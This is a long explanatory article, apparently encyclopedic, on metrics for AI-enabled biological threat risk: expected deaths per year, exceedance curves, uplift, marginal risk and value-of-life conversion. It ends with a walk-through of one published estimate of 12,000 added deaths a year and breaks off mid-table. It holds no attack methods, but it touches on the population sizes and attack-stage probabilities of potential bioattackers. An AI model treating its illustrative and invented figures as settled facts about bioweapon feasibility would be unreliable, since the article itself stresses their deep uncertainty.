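# Units and metrics for AI-enabled biological threat risk, and the limits of a single number

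## What a risk figure for AI-enabled biological threats measures

An AI-enabled biological threat is a possible biological harm, such as a deliberate epidemic, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes more likely or more severe. AI developers, governments and researchers try to estimate the size of these threats to help decide which safeguards a system needs and how much those safeguards are worth. Some analysts estimate expected deaths per year, while others estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic above some death toll. Developers often report how much a system improves people's performance on biological tasks. These measures are not interchangeable, and a threat that looks large on one can look negligible on another.

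### How AI could change biological risk

A biological attack takes a chain of steps, from forming harmful intent to making a biological agent and releasing it. AI could give more people the ability to carry out the technical steps. It could also lead to more attempts, if people who would have dismissed the idea as hopeless come to think they might succeed, and it could increase the harm an attack does.

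At a meeting of technical and policy experts summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that general-purpose systems, particularly large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), can give a wider range of users access to biological knowledge and problem-solving. Others were more concerned that specialised biological design tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do. In a risk estimate, wider access mostly changes the expected number of attacks, while greater capability among sophisticated actors mostly changes how many people an attack might kill.

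Researchers disagree about how far a gain in knowledge raises the chance of an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review, points out that access to information is an early step, and that an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill. None of the experiments it reviewed that compared a language model with the internet alone established a statistically significant advantage for the model. Those experiments used models now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But help with one step raises the risk of an attack only as far as the other steps allow, and this holds for any model.

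*AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a similar split among experts over the risk of attacks by non-state actors. Those who are less worried cite the practical difficulty of such attacks and the lack of a major one in recent decades, while those who are more worried cite laboratory demonstrations and falling barriers to knowledge.

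### Why nobody can simply count the deaths

An analyst can reliably estimate the yearly risk from road traffic by dividing recorded deaths by the number of years recorded. Deliberate biological attacks have been too rare for this method, and they have killed few people.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American media companies and politicians. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) identified 22 cases and five deaths. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) reports that 751 people fell ill after members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, in 1984. That attack appears to have killed nobody. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents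 between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 letters caused deaths.

Totals vary between compilers, and much depends on what each counts as an incident. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries, or about 0.18 deaths per year and 0.27 deaths per attack. The Oregon attack alone would account for nearly all of the injuries. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, nearly four times as many in a shorter period. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that many entries in their figures are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

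For attacks by states, Millett and Snyder-Beattie give figures from Japan's biological warfare in China: an average of 330 casualties per attack on a town, and an estimated 30,000 deaths from one attack that started a regional outbreak. They call the data sparse and sometimes controversial, and the true rate of attacks highly uncertain.

The historical record is even less informative about very large events. No terrorist attack killed a million people in the fifty years from 1970 to 2019. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, fifty years without one would still occur about 60% of the time. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year, they would occur about 99.5% of the time. The record therefore favours the lower chance by less than two to one, although the two chances differ by a factor of a hundred. If attacks have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much or most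 of the average harm, then the record provides almost no evidence about the part of the distribution that matters most. Nearly all of those years also came before capable AI systems, so at best they describe the baseline risk, which is the risk without the AI capability in question.

### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

The different units share a basis in an engineering definition of risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), written during public controversy over nuclear power, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

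Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the complete set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of its damage. The set can be laid out as a table with one row per scenario. For biological threats, one row might give the probability that a small group causes an outbreak that kills between 10 and 100 people, and another the probability of a state attack that kills tens of thousands.

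The analyst turns the table into a curve by ordering the rows by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total at any row is the chance of damage at least that great. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these totals against damage the risk curve, and other analysts call it an exceedance curve.

Kaplan and Garrick prefer "probability and consequence" to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence", because multiplication can give a likely small accident the same risk figure as an unlikely disaster, and they consider the two clearly different. They also consider a single curve of frequency against damage insufficient, because the analyst does not know the true frequency of each scenario. Their fuller definition uses a family of curves, each for a different level of confidence. For any level of damage, the 90% curve shows the frequency that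 the analyst is 90% confident the true frequency does not exceed. A credible interval expresses the same kind of uncertainty about a single number, as a range that an estimator believes contains the true value with a stated probability.

A risk figure for AI-enabled biological threats requires probabilities for events that may never have happened. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, from probability, which is a degree of belief. On their scale, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence one would have that a blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce a number of 632 or less. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is the confidence one would have of drawing a single marked coupon from a basket of 10,000.

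A risk figure depends on what the estimator knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. To him, reaching for the post carried no risk, but to anyone who knew about the snake it was very risky. Two analysts with different evidence can therefore give different figures without either making a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick also make the stronger claim that two rational analysts with identical evidence must agree.

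Critics of nuclear risk studies had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analyst should add a row called "other", give it a probability, and revise that probability using the evidence that no such scenario has yet occurred. They would do this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new information. The reply is sound but limited. As the calculation for fifty years without an event suggests, the absence of a rare event may shift the estimate very little, so the probability in the "other" row then rests mostly on the analyst's initial judgement.

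### The units and their formulas

Each unit in common use captures only part of the set of triplets. Even the word "risk" is ambiguous. According to a Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis, it can mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time, regardless of how bad the failure would be.

Expected deaths per year is the sum, over all possible outcomes in a year, of each outcome's probability times its deaths:

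E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, d₁ is the number of deaths in it, and so on. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, gives the version for a single scenario, p × d, where p is a probability per year, so the result is in deaths per year. "Expected" here means a weighted average. The expected roll of a die is 3.5, which no die ever shows. Similarly, a threat with 100 expected deaths per year may never kill 100 people in any year.

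Expected deaths per incident is the average number of deaths given that an incident of a defined kind occurs:

M = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …

Each q is the probability of a given toll once an incident has happened. If F is the average number of incidents per year, then E = F × M. M alone leaves out how often incidents happen, so it cannot be used to rank a common threat against a rare one.

An exceedance probability is the chance, in a stated period, of an event at least as large as a stated size. If D is the number of deaths and x the chosen size, the formula is P(D ≥ x). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* provides an example of the type. Its researchers asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. An exceedance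 curve plots this probability for every size instead of one. When D is the year's total deaths, the curve contains the expected deaths as well, because

E = P(D ≥ 1) + P(D ≥ 2) + P(D ≥ 3) + …

which is the area under the curve. The reverse does not work: many different curves enclose the same area, and nobody can recover the curve from E.

Some analysts convert deaths into money by multiplying E by the value of a statistical life, the amount that governments assign to preventing one expected death in cost-benefit analysis. At a value of $10 million, 100 expected deaths per year become $1 billion per year. This figure can be compared with the cost of a safeguard, but it adds no information about the threat and depends on a further judgement about which value to use, on which governments differ.

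Uplift, by contrast, is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. If S₁ is the success rate with AI and S₀ the success rate without it, a researcher can report uplift as a difference, S₁ − S₀, or as a ratio, S₁ ÷ S₀. The choice matters because a rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both gains of ten percentage points, but the first triples the success rate and the second multiplies it by only 1.2.

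The formula for uplift includes neither the number of attackers nor the number of deaths. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish hazard from risk with the example of an ocean crossing, in which the ocean is the hazard and the risk depends on whether one goes by rowboat or by liner. Uplift measures an aspect of the hazard. To estimate risk, an analyst also needs to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, what else would stop them, and how much harm would follow. A capability threshold, the level of AI performance at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, is likewise defined by performance and doesn't establish whether the number of deaths corresponding to that level is tolerable.

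### What a reader needs to know beside the figure

A number in any of these units means little without several other details, including the period it covers. If a yearly chance p stays constant and the years are independent, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century. Neither assumption is reliable when AI systems change from month to month, which is a good reason to name a calendar year, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

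The same number of expected deaths can mean very different odds for each person, depending on the size of the population. If 100 expected deaths per year are spread over the world's roughly 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 80 million. If all the deaths fall in one country of 50 million, the yearly risk there is 1 in 500,000.

The author must also define what counts as an incident. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats military use, testing on people and misuse by non-state actors as separate kinds of intentional use, and puts accidents in another category. "Human-caused epidemic", taken literally, covers accidents as well as attacks. "Bioterrorism" excludes accidents and attacks by states, including the wartime attacks in China.

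A risk figure also depends on which harm it counts. The Oregon attack killed no one but made far more people ill than the 2001 letters did. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage at once by replacing the risk curve with a surface, which gives the chance of exceeding both a given number of deaths and a given level of, say, property loss. The surface is more complete than the curve but harder to read.

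The omission most likely to mislead is whether a figure is total or marginal. Total risk includes everything that could happen with the AI capability in the world. Marginal risk is the total minus the baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the AI capability − baseline risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a figure of 12,000 additional expected deaths per year for a hypothetical future AI capability. The figure counts only deaths the capability would add, and only those from epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. It therefore measures neither the total risk of biological attack nor the effect of AI on all such attacks.

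Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Peppin and colleagues compare AI with existing tools such as the internet. A developer about to release a new model could compare it with the internet alone, or with the internet plus every AI system already available. If earlier systems already provide real help, the internet-only comparison will give a higher marginal risk. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures the risk added by AI in general and the second measures the risk added by one release. Ratios are also a problem, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% a year can be described as doubling the risk or as adding a tenth of a percentage point.

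### Two threats with the same expected deaths

Two threats to the same population can have the same expected deaths per year but differ in the other units. In an invented example, one threat consists of ten attacks a year, each of which kills ten people (10 × 10 = 100 expected deaths per year). The other is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a single attack that kills one million people (0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100).

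| Measure | Frequent small attacks | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per incident | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of at least 50 deaths in a year | 100% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least 100,000 deaths in a year | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chance of no deaths in a century | 0% | about 99% |

The last row comes from raising the yearly chance of no attack, 0.9999, to the 100th power, which gives 0.990. Over the century, the small attacks kill 10,000 people. The rare catastrophe has about a 99% chance of killing nobody and about a 1% chance of killing a million or more. Its expected toll for the century is also 10,000, although none of its possible outcomes has that number of deaths.

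The exceedance curves of the two threats cross, with the frequent attacks higher at low death tolls and the rare catastrophe higher at high ones. Kaplan and Garrick discuss this situation, using two plant designs whose risk curves differ in shape, and conclude that nobody can readily call either risk the bigger one. An analyst can force a ranking by weighting each level of damage by how bad it is and averaging. Expected deaths per year is one such average, with weights that make a million deaths exactly a million times as bad as one. Kaplan and Garrick accept that such averages are possible but warn that they lose a great deal of information. They suggest that a decision-maker might do better to compare the curves and ask whether the preferred option is worth its extra cost.

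The difference also affects how easily anyone could tell from experience whether a safeguard works. A safeguard that halved the number of small attacks would save 50 lives a year, and the effect would appear in the statistics almost immediately. A safeguard that halved the chance of the rare catastrophe would also prevent 50 expected deaths a year, but even a century of data would probably not reveal the effect, because a century without a single death would be about 99% likely without the safeguard and 99.5% likely with it.

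## The case for expected deaths per year as the common unit

Expected deaths per year gives decision-makers a common unit for comparing unlike threats. A developer choosing which safeguards to build, or a government dividing money between biosecurity and cybersecurity, must weigh such threats against each other and against costs. They will compare the threats with or without a common unit, but without one nobody else can check the comparison. The estimate does leave out whether the deaths would come a few at a time or all at once.

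In AI governance, this argument has developed mainly through work on risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They recommend using the same units for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and suggest expected fatalities as one option. They acknowledge that regulators more often use several limits, each setting a maximum likelihood for a given level of harm.

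Under their proposal, risk estimates would inform a release decision but not determine it. A developer would use a risk threshold to decide where to set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system.

### Comparing unlike threats

AI companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's describes operations that a model can carry out. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and an outsider could not tell which company was accepting more risk. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10. OpenAI's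 threshold led to extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, even though it performed worse, while Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold. The paper proposes translating such thresholds into expected harm per year so that outsiders can compare and audit them.

A common unit also lets readers compare AI risks with other risks. A health minister can compare 100 expected deaths per year with the yearly deaths from road traffic or influenza. Koessler and colleagues favour stating marginal risk in absolute terms, which suits this comparison better than a ratio does.

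Other industries already regulate this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds provide the most direct link between risk and effects on society. But it considers them hard to apply to AI at present, and notes that the aviation limits rest on empirical data.

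### Converting deaths into money

Analysts compare deaths with the cost of safeguards by using the value of a statistical life. Governments usually derive this value from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or from the extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

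Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and prevents 40 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $400 million and the safeguard is worth its cost, but at $5 million the benefit is only $200 million and it isn't. An analyst who doesn't want to choose a value can report the cost per expected death prevented, here $7.5 million, and leave the judgement to the decision-maker.

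The conversion also makes deaths comparable with financial harm. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, and treat the value of a statistical life as the way to convert between them. They don't convert casualties to dollars in their biology section, because that would add a disputable parameter. Instead, they compare casualties directly with California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths come to $500 million, so a single dollar limit would not reproduce both parts of that law.

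The conversion leaves out non-fatal illness, lost output and social disruption unless the analyst costs them separately. It also takes a value derived from choices about small individual risks, such as paying for a safer car or demanding higher wages for dangerous work, and applies it to events that could kill a large part of a population. Those choices are not evidence that a million deaths at once are exactly a million times as bad as one.

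### The formula

For each pathway, meaning one type of actor attempting one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm per year as

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. In terms of the earlier formula E = F × M, the number of incidents F is now N × P, and M is h. The analyst calculates E for each pathway with and without AI, subtracts the second from the first, and adds up the differences.

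The following invented figures show how the calculation works.

| Pathway | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, without AI | 4 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 40 |
| Individuals, with AI | 5 | 0.3% | 10,000 | 150 |
| Organised groups, without AI | 0.5 | 1% | 20,000 | 100 |
| Organised groups, with AI | 0.5 | 1.2% | 20,000 | 120 |

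AI adds 110 expected deaths per year through individuals and 20 through organised groups, so the marginal risk is 130 expected deaths per year. Because the terms multiply, an analyst cannot get the total by adding up their separate effects. For individuals, the extra attempt alone would add 10 deaths, the higher success rate alone would add 80, and the combination of the two adds another 20. An analyst who measured only how much AI raises the success rate would miss 30 of the 110 deaths.

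For an attack with several stages, the probability of success, P, is the product of the chances of completing each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded. With four stages at 90%, 90%, 90% and 1%, P is about 0.7%. Perfect help with the first three stages would raise P only to 1%, whereas doubling the chance at the last stage would double it. This arithmetic underlies the sceptical argument that access to information adds little risk while practical barriers remain.

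That argument is weaker if an attacker has alternative routes through a stage. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give the attacker a 19% chance of getting through. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that treats such a stage as a single step will underestimate P.

### The six steps

Murray and colleagues set out six steps for obtaining the formula's inputs. They work mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

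1. The analysts choose scenarios that represent a wider field of threats. They combine types of actor, target and attack, then use history and plausibility to reduce the list. In cyber offence, the existing classifications give 560 combinations.
2. They break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the steps an attempt must complete, and the damage from a success.
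3. They estimate each of these quantities without AI, from historical rates and case studies where possible. This is the baseline.
4. They choose indicators of what AI systems can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the scenario, have the confidence of other researchers, and be hard enough that current systems still fail part of it.
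5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. For each answer they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two.
6. They combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each random draw takes one value for every input from the experts' ranges and calculates the risk, and many draws together produce a distribution.

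The resulting range expresses uncertainty about the average number of deaths per year. Even if the 90% range is 50 to 500 expected deaths per year, most years might bring none. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when the distribution has a heavy tail, and they advise modelling extreme events separately. They also had to make each scenario so detailed that adding the scenarios together gives less than the total risk for the whole domain.

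They argue that numbers are useful mainly because other people can find fault with them. To test this, they altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review and invented reasons for the false values. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data, but it would be hard to run on an assessment that used only words such as "significant". Numerical predictions can also be publicly shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply yearly damage by ten and the damage does not change, the modelers have to explain why.

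*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the six steps to nine cyber scenarios. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing the figures will let experts pinpoint where they disagree, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

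### A trial calculation for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the formula with cybercrime. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this baseline among ten pathways. They then calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year.

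The published inputs show what the total depends on. For the pathway of ransomware attacks against large companies, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million per success, for a total of $100 billion. The estimate adds 5,000 AI-assisted attempts with a 60% success rate, worth $12 billion, and leaves the success rate of the original attempts at 50%. If AI raised that rate to 60% as well, the pathway would contribute $32 billion. The total depends little on the capability that prompted the exercise. For a model that never completed the simulated network attack, the calculation would still give $49.9 billion, almost all of it from assumed growth in phishing and other low-skill crime.

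Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they did not run the Monte Carlo step. The only result they claim strongly is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year, which holds across the whole interval for the baseline. That threshold is low, since any increase above 0.2% exceeds it even with a baseline of $500 billion. It comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. A yearly average of deaths would have the same problem when compared with the law's threshold of 50 deaths in one incident.

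The calculation assumes that anyone can use the model through a public online service. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, with public access set at 1. The factor is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. It is 0.45 to 0.60 for public access with safety filters, 0.001 to 0.09 for access limited to vetted users, and almost zero for use only inside the company. If the factor of 2 also held for the invented biological example, releasing the weights would raise its 130 additional deaths to 260.

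The multiplier makes safeguards part of the estimate, and an analyst can also work backward from a target. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. But the factors are guesses that no measurements support. The wide range for vetted access reflects an assumption that vetting excludes low-skilled attackers far more effectively than it excludes states. If well-resourced actors account for most of the expected deaths from a biological threat, using one average factor for all actors would overstate how much vetting protects.

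### Why the formula yields no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues give the same formula in their biology section, with casualties as the unit of harm, but they develop only the structure of the probability of success. They assign no values to attempts or to harm per success, and they do not estimate expected casualties.

They consider sophisticated biological attacks different in kind from cybercrime. Breach reports, victim surveys and simulated attacks provide some observations for every term in the cyber formula, so analysts can correct bad estimates. For sophisticated biological attacks, the observed number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attempt, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can refine their judgements and give ranges, but they can't test the results against attacks that haven't happened.

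This removes much of the advantage that supporters claim from updating. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose because, at the usual 95% confidence level, fifty years without a million-death attack rule out only yearly chances above about 6%. A 6% yearly chance of a million deaths is 60,000 expected deaths per year.

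Anterola and colleagues identify two missing pieces of evidence. The first is an indicator that covers a whole attempt, that researchers across the field have validated, and that current AI systems have not already mastered. Anthropic's trials of how much AI helps people plan such work come closest, but they are not standardised and outsiders cannot replicate them. The second is a set of expert estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage over an explicit baseline. Existing studies each have only some of these features.

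The stage-by-stage estimates matter because AI's measured gains are largest where information is the obstacle, while physical access and practical skill still limit the later stages. Anterola and colleagues expect AI design tools and laboratory automation to weaken those limits, so they consider them only temporarily reassuring. They leave open how far success at one stage predicts success at the next, and how many alternative routes attackers have.

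To fill the gaps, they ask for a standard procedure for expert elicitation that all companies would accept. A panel including specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence would give estimates, and analysts would combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. They also want tests that cover the later stages, and more measurement of how much AI helps experts, since many current tests focus on novices.

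Nearly all of this evidence concerns the probability of success. Anterola and colleagues sketch a trigger for stronger safeguards in biology that also depends only on success. It would be met when AI multiplies the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, provided that the gain comes at the stages that now limit attackers. A developer could apply this rule without estimating attempts or deaths, so the attempt to base a threshold for biology on expected harm has so far produced a measure of uplift.

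A supporter of the expected-deaths metric can reply that a decision to release a model depends on the missing terms even when nobody estimates them. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the expected harm acceptable, and an explicit guess at the missing terms at least gives critics something to correct. Righetti made such guesses to reach his figure of 12,000 additional deaths per year.

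The reply justifies making an estimate, but the estimate may be too uncertain to settle a decision. Suppose that experts' 90% ranges span a factor of 100 for attempts, 100 for the probability of success and 1,000 for deaths per success. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for expected deaths spans a factor of about 13,000. The proposed research would address the probability of success, but even knowing that probability exactly would narrow the range only to a factor of about 4,000.

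## One estimate worked through: from laboratory tests to 12,000 deaths a year

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit AI policy research organisation, estimated every term of the expected-deaths formula for one narrow class of attacker. He wanted to connect the tests that developers run on their AI systems with the harm the results might imply. He estimated that if a trial found that AI enabled more people to complete difficult laboratory work, a government should expect 12,000 more deaths a year. He published most of his working, which shows that 12,000 is the difference between two medians. On the usual definition of expected deaths, the same inputs imply an increase of around 50,000.

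### What the estimate covers

The estimate covers only deliberate epidemics caused by individuals or groups of up to five who are not acting on the orders of a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti chose very small groups because they are among the actors least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to change the outcome. Because the scope is narrow, he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system with the capability in question.

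That capability is hypothetical, and he defines it by the results of two future studies. In one, 100 people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) spend three months on a laboratory task of fixed difficulty. A control group uses the internet and AI systems about as capable as those from 2023, while the other participants use the best available systems with refusals switched off. The system crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. In the other study, judges appointed by the US national security community score attack plans written with AI help, and the threshold is an average of 7 out of 9. Teams using only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 exercise. The estimate assumes no safeguards because it is meant to help decision-makers judge the value of safeguards.

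### The six parameters and their evidence

The model multiplies six quantities. Where the table gives three values, they are for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and everyone else.

| Parameter | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | High | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
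| Share who could do the laboratory work | Low | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | Medium | 67% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | Low | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Low | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths per epidemic | High | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

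The number of people is the easiest to estimate. Righetti counts American degrees, adjusts for wealth and outdated skills, and scales the result up to the world. His 90% range for STEM graduates is 10 million to 40 million, which is narrow for this model.

He knew of no public study that had measured novices' laboratory ability. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. Median answers to a Forecasting Research Institute survey he co-authored imply about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for people with doctorates. As a check, he used error rates from other technical work, such as surgery, and got 0.02% and 13%. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed.

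Success also depends on how long people keep trying. He estimated this from past terrorist plots and the survey, and compared the result with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He assumes that, of those who try for at least a month, 32% last three months and 8% last a year.

The third parameter covers everything outside the laboratory that could stop a technically capable person, including the police. There is no direct evidence for it, so Righetti collected success rates from loosely similar activities. Terrorists obtained the weapon in 263 of 581 recorded attempts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Elaborate heists succeeded in 18 of 23 cases. Two of 32 plots to assassinate American presidents since the Second World War injured the target. He uses the assassination rate as the lower bound and the heist rate as the upper bound, which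 gives a range from 6% to 78%.

He also documents this parameter inconsistently. In his results tables, he labels its row as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the row contains the share who would succeed. For people without doctorates, he gives 26% in the main tables and 33% in the executive summary, but writes in the text that he settled on 50%. Using 50% would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario from about 1.1% to 2.0%.

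Intent has the weakest evidence. Past cases of people who sought such weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate presidents suggests 0.1. A calculation from the number of people with extreme beliefs gives a lower bound that could be as small as 0.00002. Some survey answers went as high as 100, which Righetti treats as an upper bound because he suspects some respondents misread the question. The highest of these figures is five million times the lowest. Official records may miss most cases. For one toxin, public incidents in the United States imply a rate of about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him the true rate of intent was above ten. He expects further research to narrow this parameter less than the others, although governments may hold private information that would help.

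He estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying three judgements, 40%, 50% and 80%, and rounds the result up from 16% to 20%. He withholds much of the reasoning as sensitive, so outsiders cannot check it. Survey answers on a closely related question split into two opposed groups, and he gives them little weight.

The estimate of deaths per epidemic comes from natural epidemics, since no terrorist has yet caused one. His "high" rating reflects the amount of data on them. The range is 100,000 to 10 million deaths, a factor of 100, as wide as the range for intent among people with doctorates. Past epidemics varied enormously in size, and more data would not make the size of the next one predictable.

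### From the baseline to 12,000 deaths

Multiplying the central values reproduces the first part of the result. At baseline, about 20,000 people with doctorates could carry out an attack, along with 52,000 STEM graduates and 52,000 others. Multiplying these numbers by the attempt rates gives a yearly chance of an attack of 0.60% for people with doctorates, 0.16% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others, or 0.81% in total. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%.

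Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo draws instead of multiplying central values, and his results are close to these.

| Result | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02%–1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15%–12.75%] |
| "Expected deaths" per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] |

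The brackets show 90% credible intervals. He values each death at $8.75 million, so the 12,000 additional deaths come to about $100 billion a year. In a further scenario, AI also makes attacks more likely to spread and more deadly when they do. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but deaths rise to about 52,000 a year [4,000–985,000]. The increase over the baseline comes to about $440 billion a year.

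The money figures depend heavily on the value per death. Righetti compares several values in an appendix and marks $3 million, based on data from both rich and poor countries, as preferred. But he used the higher American figure for simplicity. At $3 million per death, the 12,000 deaths would come to $36 billion.

About three quarters of the baseline chance of attack comes from people with doctorates, although they are the smallest group, because the model makes them ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates with the same ability. Several reviewers of the draft argued that people with technical degrees are less prone to radicalisation, and others argued the opposite. If people with doctorates had the STEM graduates' baseline rate of intent, the baseline chance of an epidemic would fall from 0.16% to about 0.05%, while the chance with AI would fall only from 1.1% to 0.9%. AI would then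 appear to multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven, even though the absolute increase would be slightly smaller. In this model at least, the absolute increase is much less sensitive to the disputed assumption than the ratio is.

### Ability and intent

A trial of STEM graduates would provide evidence about one number in the table, the share of them who could do the laboratory work. Righetti also assumes that an AI system this capable would double the success rate of people with doctorates and increase everyone else's tenfold. He then doubles the rate of intent among people without doctorates, reasoning that more people would try if they knew their chances had improved. Adding these changes one at a time, using his central values, shows how much each contributes.

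| Change to the model | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
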